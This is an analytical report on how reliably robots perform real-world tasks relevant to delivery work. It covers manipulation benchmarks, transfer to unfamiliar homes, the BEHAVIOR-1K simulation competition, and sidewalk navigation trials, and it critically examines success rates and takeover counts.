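Holson calls the self-closing pull door the "bossfight of doors". The robot has to twist the lever hard and then pull, but the handle moves along an arc around the hinge. A handle 80 cm from the hinge moves about 11 cm sideways as the door opens 30 degrees. A robot that pulls in a straight line will lose its grip or strain the handle. The robot also has to keep the door from closing while it goes through, by blocking it with a second limb or by moving fast. Holson once programmed a robot to do this by conventional means, but the robot took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

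Physical Intelligence's robot learned to open the door and go through it. The company writes that no earlier robot had demonstrated the tasks on Holson's list, but a commenter on Holson's blog argues that an old Boston Dynamics video already meets the gold standard for doors. Holson's door task is easier than a courier's because the robot carries nothing, while a courier has to get through the door with a bag of soup that must stay upright.

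For the key task, Holson's rules require someone to drop a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's hand. The robot must find the right key, line it up, insert it and turn it without putting the keys down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table instead, but it still had to turn the key round in its grippers without setting it down.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined the videos of a robot using a key on a lockbox and a door. The robot was about five times slower than a person. It also turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which they took as a sign that it had been trained on these particular locks. The videos show no other locks. For deliveries, the ability to open unfamiliar locks matters more than speed, because a courier's next building will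 have a lock the courier has never seen.

### How fast the tasks fell

Holson had expected the first bronze medals within a month or two, silver and gold over the following six months, and the most difficult tasks after a year or more. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had assumed that the key and peanut butter tasks would need force sensors, but learned on a visit that Physical Intelligence's robots have none. Cameras near the fingers show the rubber and the object deforming, as when bread sinks under the knife, and the policy can estimate force from that.

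Touch may therefore matter less than Brooks argued wherever force has a visible effect, though a damp paper bag shows no visible sign that it is about to slip.

Other teams took some of the remaining medals. IHMC Robotics got its robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds in October 2025, and Sunday Robotics completed the matched-socks task. In April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed first place in three tasks that Physical Intelligence had shown. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), its robot peeled the orange 35% faster without the tool, did the unlocking task 25% faster, and turned the sock 30% faster after training on 32% fewer samples. These are press accounts of a company's claims, and they cover speed and training data rather than success rate, which matters more for deliveries.

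Holson has since published a harder set of tasks. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

### More than 99% on napkins

Another kind of trial repeats one easy task all day. Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, had a pair of fixed robot arms fold cloth napkins for 24 hours. The arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and placed it in a bin (Pierce, 2025, *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*). The company's press release, published by RoboticsTomorrow as *Dyna Robotics Unveils DYNA-1* (2025), reports a 99.4% success rate with no human intervention, at 60% of human throughput. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the trial as an internal test.

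Pierce puts the total at more than 850 napkins. By that count, the robot folded one about every 102 seconds and spoiled about five in total. The 60% figure implies a human benchmark of roughly one napkin a minute, which isn't very demanding.

This reliability took repeated training. The company used a reward model, a second program that scores the robot's actions, to help the robot find better strategies and recover from errors. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the robot needed frequent help at first, then ran alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours with limited output, and finally for 24 hours at a consistently high rate.

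Commercial use followed. Rivière and Denain report that robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, 99% of which passed quality checks. Heise describes Dyna's robots working up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries.

Napkins are also better suited than doors to unattended work, because a robot that spoils one napkin can start again with the next on the stack. A delivery robot that fails to get through a door still faces the same door, and the customer's food gets cold during the delay.

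### Epoch AI's maturity grades

Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots are to doing them commercially. For each task, they assessed the best-performing robot's reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
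| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area or scope | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; manoeuvring underwater |

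Food delivery ranks two grades above using a key, which is consistent because delivery companies have designed their services so that the robot never needs a key. A robot that had to bring food to a third-floor flat would also need skills that rank in the lower grades.

The closest match to a courier's indoor work is in the entry on taking out the trash. Loki Robotics showed a one-armed wheeled robot taking a trash bag out of a building, using the elevator on the way. It was about ten times slower than a person. Loki says its robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

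Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate that a robot's skills transfer to new conditions, and they advise readers not to assume it. The main household exceptions are folding laundry and tidying, for which there is some evidence from unfamiliar homes. In other tasks, small changes can greatly reduce a robot's success rate. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000.

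The grades are based on the best robot for each task, so they overstate what any single machine can do. They also rest largely on what companies chose to show. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, was more open than most and released an uncut hour of video of its robot sorting packages. The company claims 95% accuracy, and the robot worked about four times slower than a person.

Companies have made further announcements since the review. Physical Intelligence added short-term and long-term memory to its models in March 2026, for tasks lasting longer than ten minutes. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reported that in April Generalist claimed "production-level success rates" for its GEN-1 model. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint.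 The company says that a new task now takes only hours of local fine-tuning. If independent tests confirm these claims, a grade from February may already be too low.

### What the trials leave out

Holson chose the Olympic tasks, so Physical Intelligence couldn't design them to suit its robot. The company could still choose which tasks to attempt, and it fine-tuned policies for individual tasks. A delivery robot has to open the door, take the lift and hand over the delivery in sequence, without an engineer loading a new policy between steps.

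The uncut-video rule still lets a team discard failed attempts. At a 52% success rate, a team would need about two attempts on average to film a perfect run. The companies in these trials also mostly scored themselves, so they could place objects favourably, a practice Yakefu and colleagues observed. Outside testing may become more common. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans, involving the US standards institute NIST, for humanoid challenges at a conference in December 2026.

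Staff also do work that a success rate doesn't measure. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their training system relies on people to judge attempts, step in, and put everything back afterwards. If the robot drops the coffee, someone wipes the table and hands the robot a clean cup. Software might take over some of the supervision. Anthropic, an AI company, tested language models as supervisors of robot policies and found that newer models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail. The best supervisors helped the policy with tasks it couldn't do alone but made it slightly worse at tasks it could.

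Even so, 52% is not necessarily a lasting limit. Reinforcement learning roughly halved failures on Amin's harder tasks. If it did the same for the Olympic tasks, average success would rise from 52% to 76%. Reaching 99% would take between five and six halvings in total, but nobody has shown that each round of practice would halve failures again.

Practice on the same door also may not prepare a robot for other doors. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make Physical Intelligence's policies fail, and he estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase the demonstrations needed from nine hours to 900. That is about 22 working weeks for one person steering a robot, or a little over two weeks for a team of ten.

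## Tests in unfamiliar homes and on shared benchmarks

To find out whether a skill carries over to new places, researchers can keep some objects, instructions, rooms or whole homes out of the training data, test the robot on those, and compare its score with one from familiar conditions. The comparison matters because sticking drawers alone might make a robot do badly in a new kitchen.

The score for familiar conditions can come from testing the same policy on things it has already seen, or from testing a control, a second policy whose training data included the test home. If the control does no better than the first policy, a low score is due to the home's difficulty rather than its unfamiliarity, and collecting training data in more homes is unlikely to help.

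### Tidying homes the robot had never seen

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) used a control of this kind. Their vision-language-action model, from Physical Intelligence, learned housework partly from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots in about 100 homes. Those recordings made up 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from robot arms fixed in place in other homes, from laboratory robots, and from web images with captions and questions.

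The model acts as its own planner. Given camera images o and a command ℓ such as "clean the kitchen", it first produces a subtask s in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movements A for that subtask:

π(A, s | o, ℓ) = π(A | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ).

The command affects the robot's movements only through the subtask the model picks. If the model picks the wrong one, the robot may still carry it out with no visible error in its movements.

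In the most realistic test, the robots worked in three real kitchens and three real bedrooms that were not in the training data. They put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each task, many lasting two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success in every home, but they measured task progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

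To test whether more homes help, they also trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tried each version in mock rooms that weren't in its training data. Each version was trained on the same number of different examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount. Scores generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control trained on the test rooms themselves. Another version, trained on data from the test rooms but without the broader training, did much worse. Training across many settings helped more than training on the test rooms alone, which fits what Ossmy and colleagues found with infants' wandering paths.

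This is good evidence that household skills can transfer. Matching the control means that unfamiliarity was no longer the main cause of failure, but failures could still have been common, because a control can fail too.

Three homes is also a very small sample. Even if the robot passes in all three, it could fail in as many as 63% of homes, because a robot with that failure rate would pass in three randomly chosen homes about 5% of the time (0.37³).

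### New objects and new instructions

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Zhejiang University and the company RobbyAnt compared their training method, also called APT, with π0.5 on a real robot arm at a table. They recorded 30 demonstrations per task and fine-tuned both policies on them. The robot then had to pick a named object from among several and put it in a named container. The researchers tested transfer over 110 attempts per policy, in progressively less familiar settings.

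| Setting | APT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 29 of 30 (97%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| New objects | 17 of 20 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| New objects and containers | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| New objects, containers and surroundings | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

With 40 attempts, the 70% could be off by about 14 points either way, so the differences between the three unfamiliar settings are too small to interpret, but the drop from 97% to 70% is too large to be chance. On a task much simpler than opening a door, APT failed about one time in 30 with familiar objects and about one time in four across the unfamiliar settings combined (19 of 80).

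Xu and colleagues had a reason to want π0.5 to look weak, because they were comparing it with their own method. But the near-tie on familiar objects suggests that they set it up properly. Their result also doesn't contradict Black's, because Physical Intelligence's version was trained to tidy in about 100 homes, while Xu's copy was trained on this particular job with 30 demonstrations.

The paper explains the drop by the way robot recordings pair words with pictures. A recording may contain hundreds of camera frames but only one sentence of instruction. A network can therefore learn to guess the movement from the picture and ignore the sentence, which works until the same scene comes with a different request. APT splits the problem using Bayes' rule:

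π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a).

The first factor is how likely a movement a is in the scene v, whatever the request, and the second is how well the instruction ℓ fits that movement. APT first uses pictures alone to train the part of the network that produces movements, then adds the language instructions.

The simulated test LIBERO-PRO shows how much policies can rely on the image of the scene. It either swaps the positions of objects that a policy has trained on or changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. The well-known policies OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% in every version. In Xu's comparison, π0.5 averaged 11%, and the best version of APT averaged 27%.

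On the real arm, π0.5 sometimes grasped the wrong object, such as when it confused an eggplant with a grape because their colours were similar. It handled reworded instructions well when they came one at a time. But when a single prompt described two jobs, it nearly always failed. It kept putting every object into the first job's storage box and never started the second job. Delivery notes often contain two instructions ("go round the back, then leave it with the neighbour"), so a robot might need other software to separate them first.

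### BEHAVIOR: household chores in simulation

Tests like these are hard to compare because each laboratory has its own robot, objects and rooms. A shared benchmark gives every team the same tasks and scoring. One of the most ambitious for housework is BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities. The Stanford University group that runs it holds a yearly competition on a subset of the activities.

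Stanford's AI Index for 2026, an annual survey of AI progress, reports the best result as 12.4% success on "real household tasks". People do these tasks in real life, but the robots and houses in the test are simulated. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) describes a benchmark that runs in a simulator called OmniGibson, which models fluids and flexible materials as well as solid objects. In Myers's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*, a news item from the same Stanford institute that publishes the AI Index, a member of the BEHAVIOR team also refers to "high-fidelity simulation". In a survey of 60 people, OmniGibson's images looked more realistic than those of other simulators, but this is little evidence that its friction and contact forces are accurate.

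The simulated robot has wheels, a torso that bends, and two arms with grippers. Its tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of each task. Each attempt has a time limit and counts as a full success only if every goal condition is met. Teams also receive a "Q-score", which measures task progress as the share of conditions met.

The 12.4% figure, from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025), is the winner's full-task success rate on test cases the organisers kept secret. Another team reached 14.4% on the published cases but only 11.4% on the secret ones. Five of the 18 teams never completed a task.

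The figure is now out of date. He, Ye and colleagues, who came second in the 2026 competition, reproduce the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated houses | 3 | 7 |
| Time allowed, compared with the average person | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Secret test attempts per team | 500 | 2,000 |
| Best full-task success | 12.4% | 48.2% |
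| Best Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |

Easier tasks don't explain most of the rise, though they might explain some of it, since half of the 2026 tasks were new. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He's system succeeded in 38.1% of published test cases, compared with 14.4% for the best team a year earlier, even though it was allowed less time. The North Star, which won in 2026, scored 7.6% under the same name in 2025.

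The 2026 winner also got further in its failed attempts, meeting about 39% of the goal conditions on average, compared with about 16% for the 2025 winner.

### What the BEHAVIOR scores measure

Most of the failures behind the 12.4% and 48.2% figures happened in familiar houses, on tasks with 200 demonstrations each, so neither figure is a robot's success rate in an unfamiliar house. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) specified that only the positions of the relevant objects and the robot's starting position would change between training and test. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's report, states that the competition included no new object categories, no new tasks and no test of language understanding. The policy also received a number identifying the task.

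Some of the progress in 2026 came from adapting more closely to the known tasks. Seventeen of the 100 tasks start in the same kitchen, and a policy may be unable to identify its task from that view alone. He et al. sorted the tasks into 17 groups, so that no two in a group began in the same room, and trained a small add-on network for each group. Success rose from 21.3% to 26.9%. This approach makes sense for a competition, but it would not help a robot in a building it had never entered.

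The published results also show that these systems are far from reliable. The system built by He's team succeeded in 40.9% of published test cases in its normal runs. Across all the team's past evaluations, 79.5% of the cases had at least one success. So in many of these cases, some version of the system could do the task at least once but not dependably.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry, from the team that won in 2025. The entry's learned policy had a Q-score of at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on eight.

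Larchenko and colleagues write that a single failed grasp ends many attempts, because the demonstrations contain almost no examples of recovery. They tried a version of DAgger, which addresses this weakness. They reloaded failures in the simulator and had a person steer the robot out of them. On a task that involved setting up a coffee station, adding 70 such corrections raised the Q-score from 0.267 to 0.367, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Corrections seemed to help less as the main policy improved, and the team didn't have time to collect them for all 100 tasks.

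GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, controlled the robot on 14 hard tasks by writing short programs. It practised each task in the simulator beforehand, where it could save the scene and try again. Its average Q-score on those tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

That is a striking gain for a model that was not built to control robots, and it may weaken the case that vast amounts of robot data are necessary. But the test conditions were easier than those a real robot would face when, for example, going through a closing door. The simulation paused while the model was processing, and an attempt typically took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the events it simulated. Positions computed from the simulated depth camera were also accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre.

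### Why another simulated benchmark gives 89%

The AI Index reports the BEHAVIOR figure alongside a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, an older benchmark. Both benchmarks are simulated, so the gap between the figures has to come from the tasks, not from a difference between simulation and reality.

RLBench uses a robot arm fixed at a table, with everything it needs within reach. Its tasks are short, such as closing a jar or sliding a block. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR competition, the demonstrations averaged 397 seconds (about 6.6 minutes). The robot had to drive between rooms, find things and use both arms.

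Task length alone could explain much of the gap, since success rates multiply over independent steps. A robot that succeeds at 89.4% of short tasks would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time. Larchenko and colleagues divided the BEHAVIOR tasks into two to nine stages each, and at 89.4% per stage a robot would still complete all nine about 36% of the time. The comparison is rough because a stage can contain several actions, but it suggests the individual steps are harder too.

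A lower score therefore doesn't make BEHAVIOR a more realistic guide to how robots perform on a street. Driving down an empty sidewalk is easier for a robot than cooking a meal, but carrying a bag through two doors and up in a lift is more like BEHAVIOR's tasks, because it involves many steps that depend on each other.

### Which small changes break a policy

A benchmark can also show which changes affect a working policy. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulated kitchen attempt twice, changing one thing the second time. The objects, instruction and random numbers stayed the same, so any difference in the outcome came from that change.

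The researchers started with 16 tasks that the policy, called GR00T N1.5, had trained on. They kept only the four it could complete at least 12 times out of 20 with nothing changed: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet. Two other policies met that threshold on none of the tasks, with one and two successes in 40 attempts. The results below therefore describe one policy on its best tasks. With nothing changed, it succeeded in 73.8% of attempts at those four tasks.

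| What changed | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting (80%, 60%, 40% of normal) | 72.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| Angle of the outside camera (up to 2°, 6°, 10°) | 73.8% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Robot's starting position (shifts of about 2, 5, 10 cm, with some rotation) | 66.3% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Blurred images | 55.0% | 22.5% | 0% |

Dim light barely affected the policy's success rate, but blur reduced it sharply, to zero at the strongest setting. Rain or dirt on a lens might have a similar effect outdoors, although a company could train its policy on blurred images, clean the lens or stop the robot.

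The starting position may be the bigger problem for deliveries, because a robot that has just driven to a door will rarely stop in exactly the right place. In the simulation, a shift of about 10 cm lowered this policy's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and by 55 points when the task was rinsing the sink.

Wang and colleagues also divided each task into milestones and recorded the first one the robot missed. Among attempts that succeeded without blur but failed with it, the robot tended to fail earlier as the blur got stronger. It missed the first milestone in 8 of 22 failures with mild blur, 26 of 44 with medium blur, and all 59 with strong blur.

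The paper's comparison between mild blur and a medium change of camera angle is less convincing. Both cut the success rate by 18.8 points, but the paper emphasises that 36% of the blur failures (8 of 22) came before the first milestone, against 19% of the camera failures (4 of 21). With so few failures, that difference could be due to chance.

How far a delivery robot gets before it fails matters, because a robot that fails to grasp the door handle can try again, but one that fails halfway through the door may block the entrance.

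Small overall effects can also hide changes in individual attempts. Turning the camera by up to two degrees, which changes the picture only slightly, left the success rate unchanged. But it changed the outcome of 8 of the 80 attempts, four from success to failure and four from failure to success.

### Comparisons scored by outsiders

Simulation makes it easy to repeat an attempt exactly, but the result may not hold on a real robot. Wang and colleagues say their results still need to be checked on one. Real-robot trials avoid this problem, but the team that built the policy usually runs and scores them.

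Two projects try to fix this. Yakefu and colleagues' RoboChallenge runs other teams' policies on its own robots, using a set of tabletop tasks called Table30. RoboArena spreads testing over several places and, as He and colleagues describe it, compares policies in double-blind pairs. Judges watch two policies attempt a task without knowing which is which, then say which did better.

Paired judgements produce a ranking. A standard way to compute one gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

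P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

If policy A wins three out of four comparisons with policy B, then θ_A − θ_B = ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference between the two strengths matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The ranking would be the same whether A nearly always works and B often fails, or both fail most of the time and A usually gets a little further. A company can therefore use the ranking to choose a policy, but not to estimate how often that policy will need rescuing.

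Scores from a large simulated competition can also separate teams, unless the scores are very close. With 2,000 attempts, the margin of error on the 2026 winner's 48.2% is about two percentage points, if the attempts are independent. The winner is therefore clearly ahead of second place, at 41.2%, but second and third place, at 39.6%, are too close to rank on full-task success.

### From a benchmark score to a street

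Two thousand attempts would be enough to measure a failure rate on a street fairly well if they had taken place there. The difficulty is that a failure rate belongs to a particular mix of conditions. Write fᵢ for the robot's failure rate in condition i and wᵢ for the share of trips on which it meets that condition. Its overall failure rate is then

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Benchmarks estimate some of the f's, but whoever designs the test chooses the w's. BEHAVIOR, for example, gives turning on a radio the same weight as cooking a meal because each is one task.

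Xu's results show how much the overall failure rate depends on the weights (w). APT failed 3.3% of the time with familiar objects and 30% of the time when the objects, containers and surroundings were all new. If nine jobs in ten were familiar and the rest were entirely new, it would fail on 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 6% of them. If only half were familiar, the same policy would fail on nearly 17%.

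A delivery company can choose some of its w's by keeping to streets and customers that its robots know, but not all of them, since a water company may dig up the sidewalk overnight. For many street conditions, nobody has measured the f's in a benchmark. The BEHAVIOR houses have no turning cars, for example, and Black's kitchens had no kerbs. A robot's chance of tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is a poor guide to its chance of getting round a parked van, which depends more on navigation than on handling objects.

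## Outdoor trials of robots finding their way along sidewalks

A sidewalk robot doesn't need a gripper to get around a parked van, and on a wide path an error of a few centimetres does no harm. But throughout the trip it has to keep locating itself, detecting the ground and obstacles, predicting what people will do, choosing a path, crossing roads and stopping safely.

### The steps and their typical faults

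A satellite receiver works out its position from the time radio signals take to arrive. Between tall buildings some signals bounce off a wall and arrive late, which can put the computed position on the wrong side of the street. A robot can compensate by measuring its own movement, but a one-degree error in heading puts it 1.7 m off line after 100 m, which is more than the width of a 1.5 m sidewalk. The robot therefore also has to sense the sidewalk ahead.

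Cameras and laser scanners can misjudge or miss objects on the sidewalk. A small bin nearby and a large one far away can look the same to a single camera. A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, but most of that light passes through clean glass. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that winter dirt and snow on a bus shelter make its glass easier to detect, while rain can make it transparent again. Snow on the ground, however, hides the kerb and the ramp. A doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor, because sound does not go through glass.

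A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers nearly 3 m in two seconds, so a path that is clear when the robot plans it may be blocked when the robot gets there. The gap between two people who are talking looks like free space to the robot, but walking through it would be rude. In a dense crowd, every path may cross somebody's predicted path, in which case the robot remains stopped.

Sidewalk robots also need to choose which streets to take. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* treats travel times as uncertain and looks for routes that remain good when those times vary, using a Stockholm zone that admits only electric vehicles as a realistic setting. Suppose one route usually takes 12 minutes but takes 30 on one trip in ten because of a crowd, while another always takes 14. The first is slightly faster on average (13.8 minutes), but the second is better for hot food. Either route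 could still be blocked by construction that the map doesn't show.

At a road, the robot has to find the dropped kerb and judge the traffic. Crossing 12 m at 1.2 m/s takes ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m. Without a signal, the robot therefore has to judge traffic reliably from more than a block away.

Robots usually stop when there is any doubt, and at walking pace they can do so quickly. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², stops in about 1.3 m. But a robot that stops halfway over a crossing is itself in danger, and one that stops on a narrow path can block a wheelchair.

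### Maps or learned policies

An engineered system handles each step in a separate module. One module matches sensor readings against a detailed map made beforehand, others detect and track objects, and a planner searches for a safe path. Engineers can know where in the system to correct a fault. For example, after a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, the company changed its software so that robots slow down near shelters.

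He, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Imitation to Alignment* that maps are hard to maintain on sidewalks, where layouts change and reliable mapping is expensive. A learned navigation policy can work without a map. It uses recent camera frames and the direction of the goal to produce a short path for the next few seconds. It can in principle be used in a new city from the first day, but when it fails, there may be no single module to repair.

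Most of the training data comes from people driving robots remotely. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) describes one public collection, FrodoBots-2K, as thousands of hours of such driving on sidewalks in more than ten cities. The number of hours overstates how varied the driving is. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) started with about 8,000 hours from the same company's robots, which were clustered in separate places because each robot stays near its home base. So much of the driving was straight ahead that the study gave turns extra weight in training. It also removed stretches where the robot stood still, which makes sense for learning to move but may remove examples of waiting at a kerb.

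### The Earth Rover Challenge

FrodoBots also co-organises the Earth Rover Challenge, a competition in which AI systems and people steer the same rovers on the same missions. The rover weighs under 5 kg and moves at about 3 km/h. The published rules for the first edition describe a mission as a series of map checkpoints, from perhaps 100 m in a quiet park to 1 km along a crowded sidewalk with roads to cross. Each mission is worth 1 to 10 points depending on its difficulty. An assistant walks behind the rover, and a team scores nothing for a mission if the assistant has to step in. Teams could practise at some sites, but the competition added places they had not seen.

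The human drivers had won earlier tournaments. Like the software, they received video about half a second late, by which time the rover had moved some 40 cm. Their scores therefore show what a skilled person can do with this rover's cameras and connection, so any gap between their scores and the software's comes from the driving, not the hardware.

| Edition | Best AI score | Best human score | AI as a share of that year's best human |
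|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, 2024 | 15.4 | 42.0 | 37% |
| Atlanta, 2025 | 23.78 | 30.0 | 79% |

The organisers of the Earth Rover Challenge report the 2025 result as 57% of the best human score from any year, which was 42.0. But the human score fell by 12 points between editions, which suggests the missions or conditions were different. Comparing AI and human scores from the same year is safer, and on that basis the AI teams closed much of the gap with humans in about seven months.

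A team could score even 79% by finishing the easy missions and failing the ones with roads to cross, so the score is not a success rate. The rover also only has to come within 15 m of a checkpoint to count as having arrived. That tolerance allows for poor satellite positions, but a rover could meet it from the wrong side of a street, which would not be acceptable to a customer waiting at a door for a delivery.

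The winning AI entry in 2025, from the National University of Singapore, combined the two approaches to navigation. NUS Computing describes a system in which an adapted image model predicts which ground the rover can cross, and a further step fuses paths. A policy that had learned by imitation came second among the eight AI teams, its developer reports in *2nd Place in the 2025 Earth Rover Challenge!* One contest between student teams can't settle which approach is better. The organisers scheduled a third edition for 30 September and 1 October 2026 in Pittsburgh, with a new endurance track on which a single policy must drive outdoors, indoors and off-road.

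### Learned policies on real sidewalks

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, use ordinary recordings to manufacture the examples of recovery that demonstrations lack. They had about 50 hours of teleoperated driving by Coco Robotics' robots in US cities. From each clip they estimate the distance to everything in view, build a cloud of coloured points, and render what the camera would have seen if the robot had drifted sideways by

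Δ(τ) = α sin(πτ / L),

where τ is the time since the start of the clip, L its length and α the largest drift. The drift grows from zero to α and shrinks back to zero. The policy sees the pictures from the first part of this curve and learns to drive the rest, back to the original path. No expert has to stand by, as in DAgger, though the invented pictures can only show mistakes that the researchers thought of.

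The researchers tested the policy, called MIMIC, on four real routes of 20, 20, 50 and 400 m, by day and by night. A pedestrian deliberately walked across the robot's path twice on each route. They compared MIMIC with CityWalker, a policy trained on web videos, both in its original form and after retraining on the Coco recordings.

| | CityWalker | CityWalker, retrained | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
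| Reached the goal | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Avoided the pedestrian | 18% | 29% | 76% |
| Human takeovers on the 400 m task | 19 | 11 | 4 |

MIMIC was clearly the best of the three, but it failed to avoid the pedestrian in about a quarter of the staged crossings. He, Ma and colleagues don't state how many runs the four takeovers cover, so a rate per kilometre can't be calculated.

Three months later, much the same group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published *From Imitation to Alignment*, which describes a policy called FlowPilot. FlowPilot learned from 300 hours of driving by 281 teleoperated robots. It steers using one camera and a satellite position. Because that position is noisy, the researchers hid the goal from the policy 90% of the time during training. Otherwise it tends to head straight for the goal and take too little account of the sidewalk.

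They then adapted the policy to the particular robot it would drive. An operator watched FlowPilot's planned path on a laptop and took over with a joystick whenever the plan looked unsafe or rude. Each takeover produced a pair, the path the policy wanted and the path the person drove. FlowPilot chooses among 64 typical paths by giving each a probability. If p⁻ is the probability of the rejected path and p⁺ that of the human's, training reduces a penalty that in its simplest form is

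ln(1 + p⁻/p⁺).

If the policy assigns 60% probability to its own path and 10% to the human's, the penalty is ln 7, or about 1.9. If training changes these probabilities to 20% and 40%, the penalty falls to about 0.4. Other terms keep the policy close to what it had already learned.

This restrained tuning raised FlowPilot's success rate on simulated 20 m stretches with obstacles from 42% to 55%. A version of DAgger trained on the same amount of correction data lowered it to 31%, and the robot left the sidewalk in 30% of attempts instead of 1%. Corrections are valuable, as theory predicts, but a careless update can make the robot perform worse overall.

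The outdoor trial covered 16 routes totaling about 2.8 km. He, Liu and colleagues report that a person drove 1.2% of the distance with the tuned policy, 2.0% before tuning, and between 8% and 15% with three older policies. The researchers later ran FlowPilot for another 17.8 km at dusk and at night, and tuning again reduced the takeovers. They left the older policies out of most of these runs because several had behaved too unpredictably on long routes to be safe.

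At 1.2% of the distance, a person would drive about 24 m of a 2 km delivery. This percentage understates how much the robot depends on human help. In one of FlowPilot's typical failures, it meets pedestrians in a narrow passage and keeps stopping. In another, it waits at a crosswalk for as long as a pedestrian stands nearby. A person might need to steer only 2 m to end such a deadlock, but the robot could not complete the delivery without that help.

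### Failures per delivery

In *SidewalkBench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), from UCLA and Coco, tested nine learned policies on simulated streets, including 36.5 km of long routes. After each failure, the software put the robot back on course and kept counting. The best policy, OpenPilot, had learned from 1,000 hours of sidewalk driving and failed 0.68 times per 100 m on the computer-generated routes. From this rate, Liu and colleagues estimate that a 2 km food delivery would need 13.6 human takeovers, about one every two minutes.

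Short trials can hide a rate like that. If failures strike at random at a rate of λ per metre, the chance of covering d metres without one is

P = e^(−λd).

At a constant failure rate of λ = 0.0068 per metre, a robot would complete a 20 m trial 87% of the time but a 2 km trip without help only about once in 800,000 attempts. Real failures cluster at crossings and in crowds, so the 2 km estimate shouldn't be taken literally, but a robot that succeeds in 87% of 20 m trials could still need frequent rescue.

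The separate tests with pedestrians show where the difficulty lies. In each, the robot had 10 to 20 m to cover.

| What the simulated pedestrians did | OpenPilot | Best of the nine policies |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians | 82% | 82% |
| Stood in the way | 83% | 83% |
| Stood talking | 48% | 48% |
| Queued | 35% | 35% |
| Walked towards the robot | 16% | 44% |
| Came from the side | 35% | 65% |
| Overtook it | 95% | 95% |
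| Used the same crosswalk | 0% | 14% |
| Gestured to it to stop | 4% | 12% |

The policies can treat one motionless person like any other obstacle, but they do much worse when they have to recognize that three people form a queue or that a raised hand means stop.

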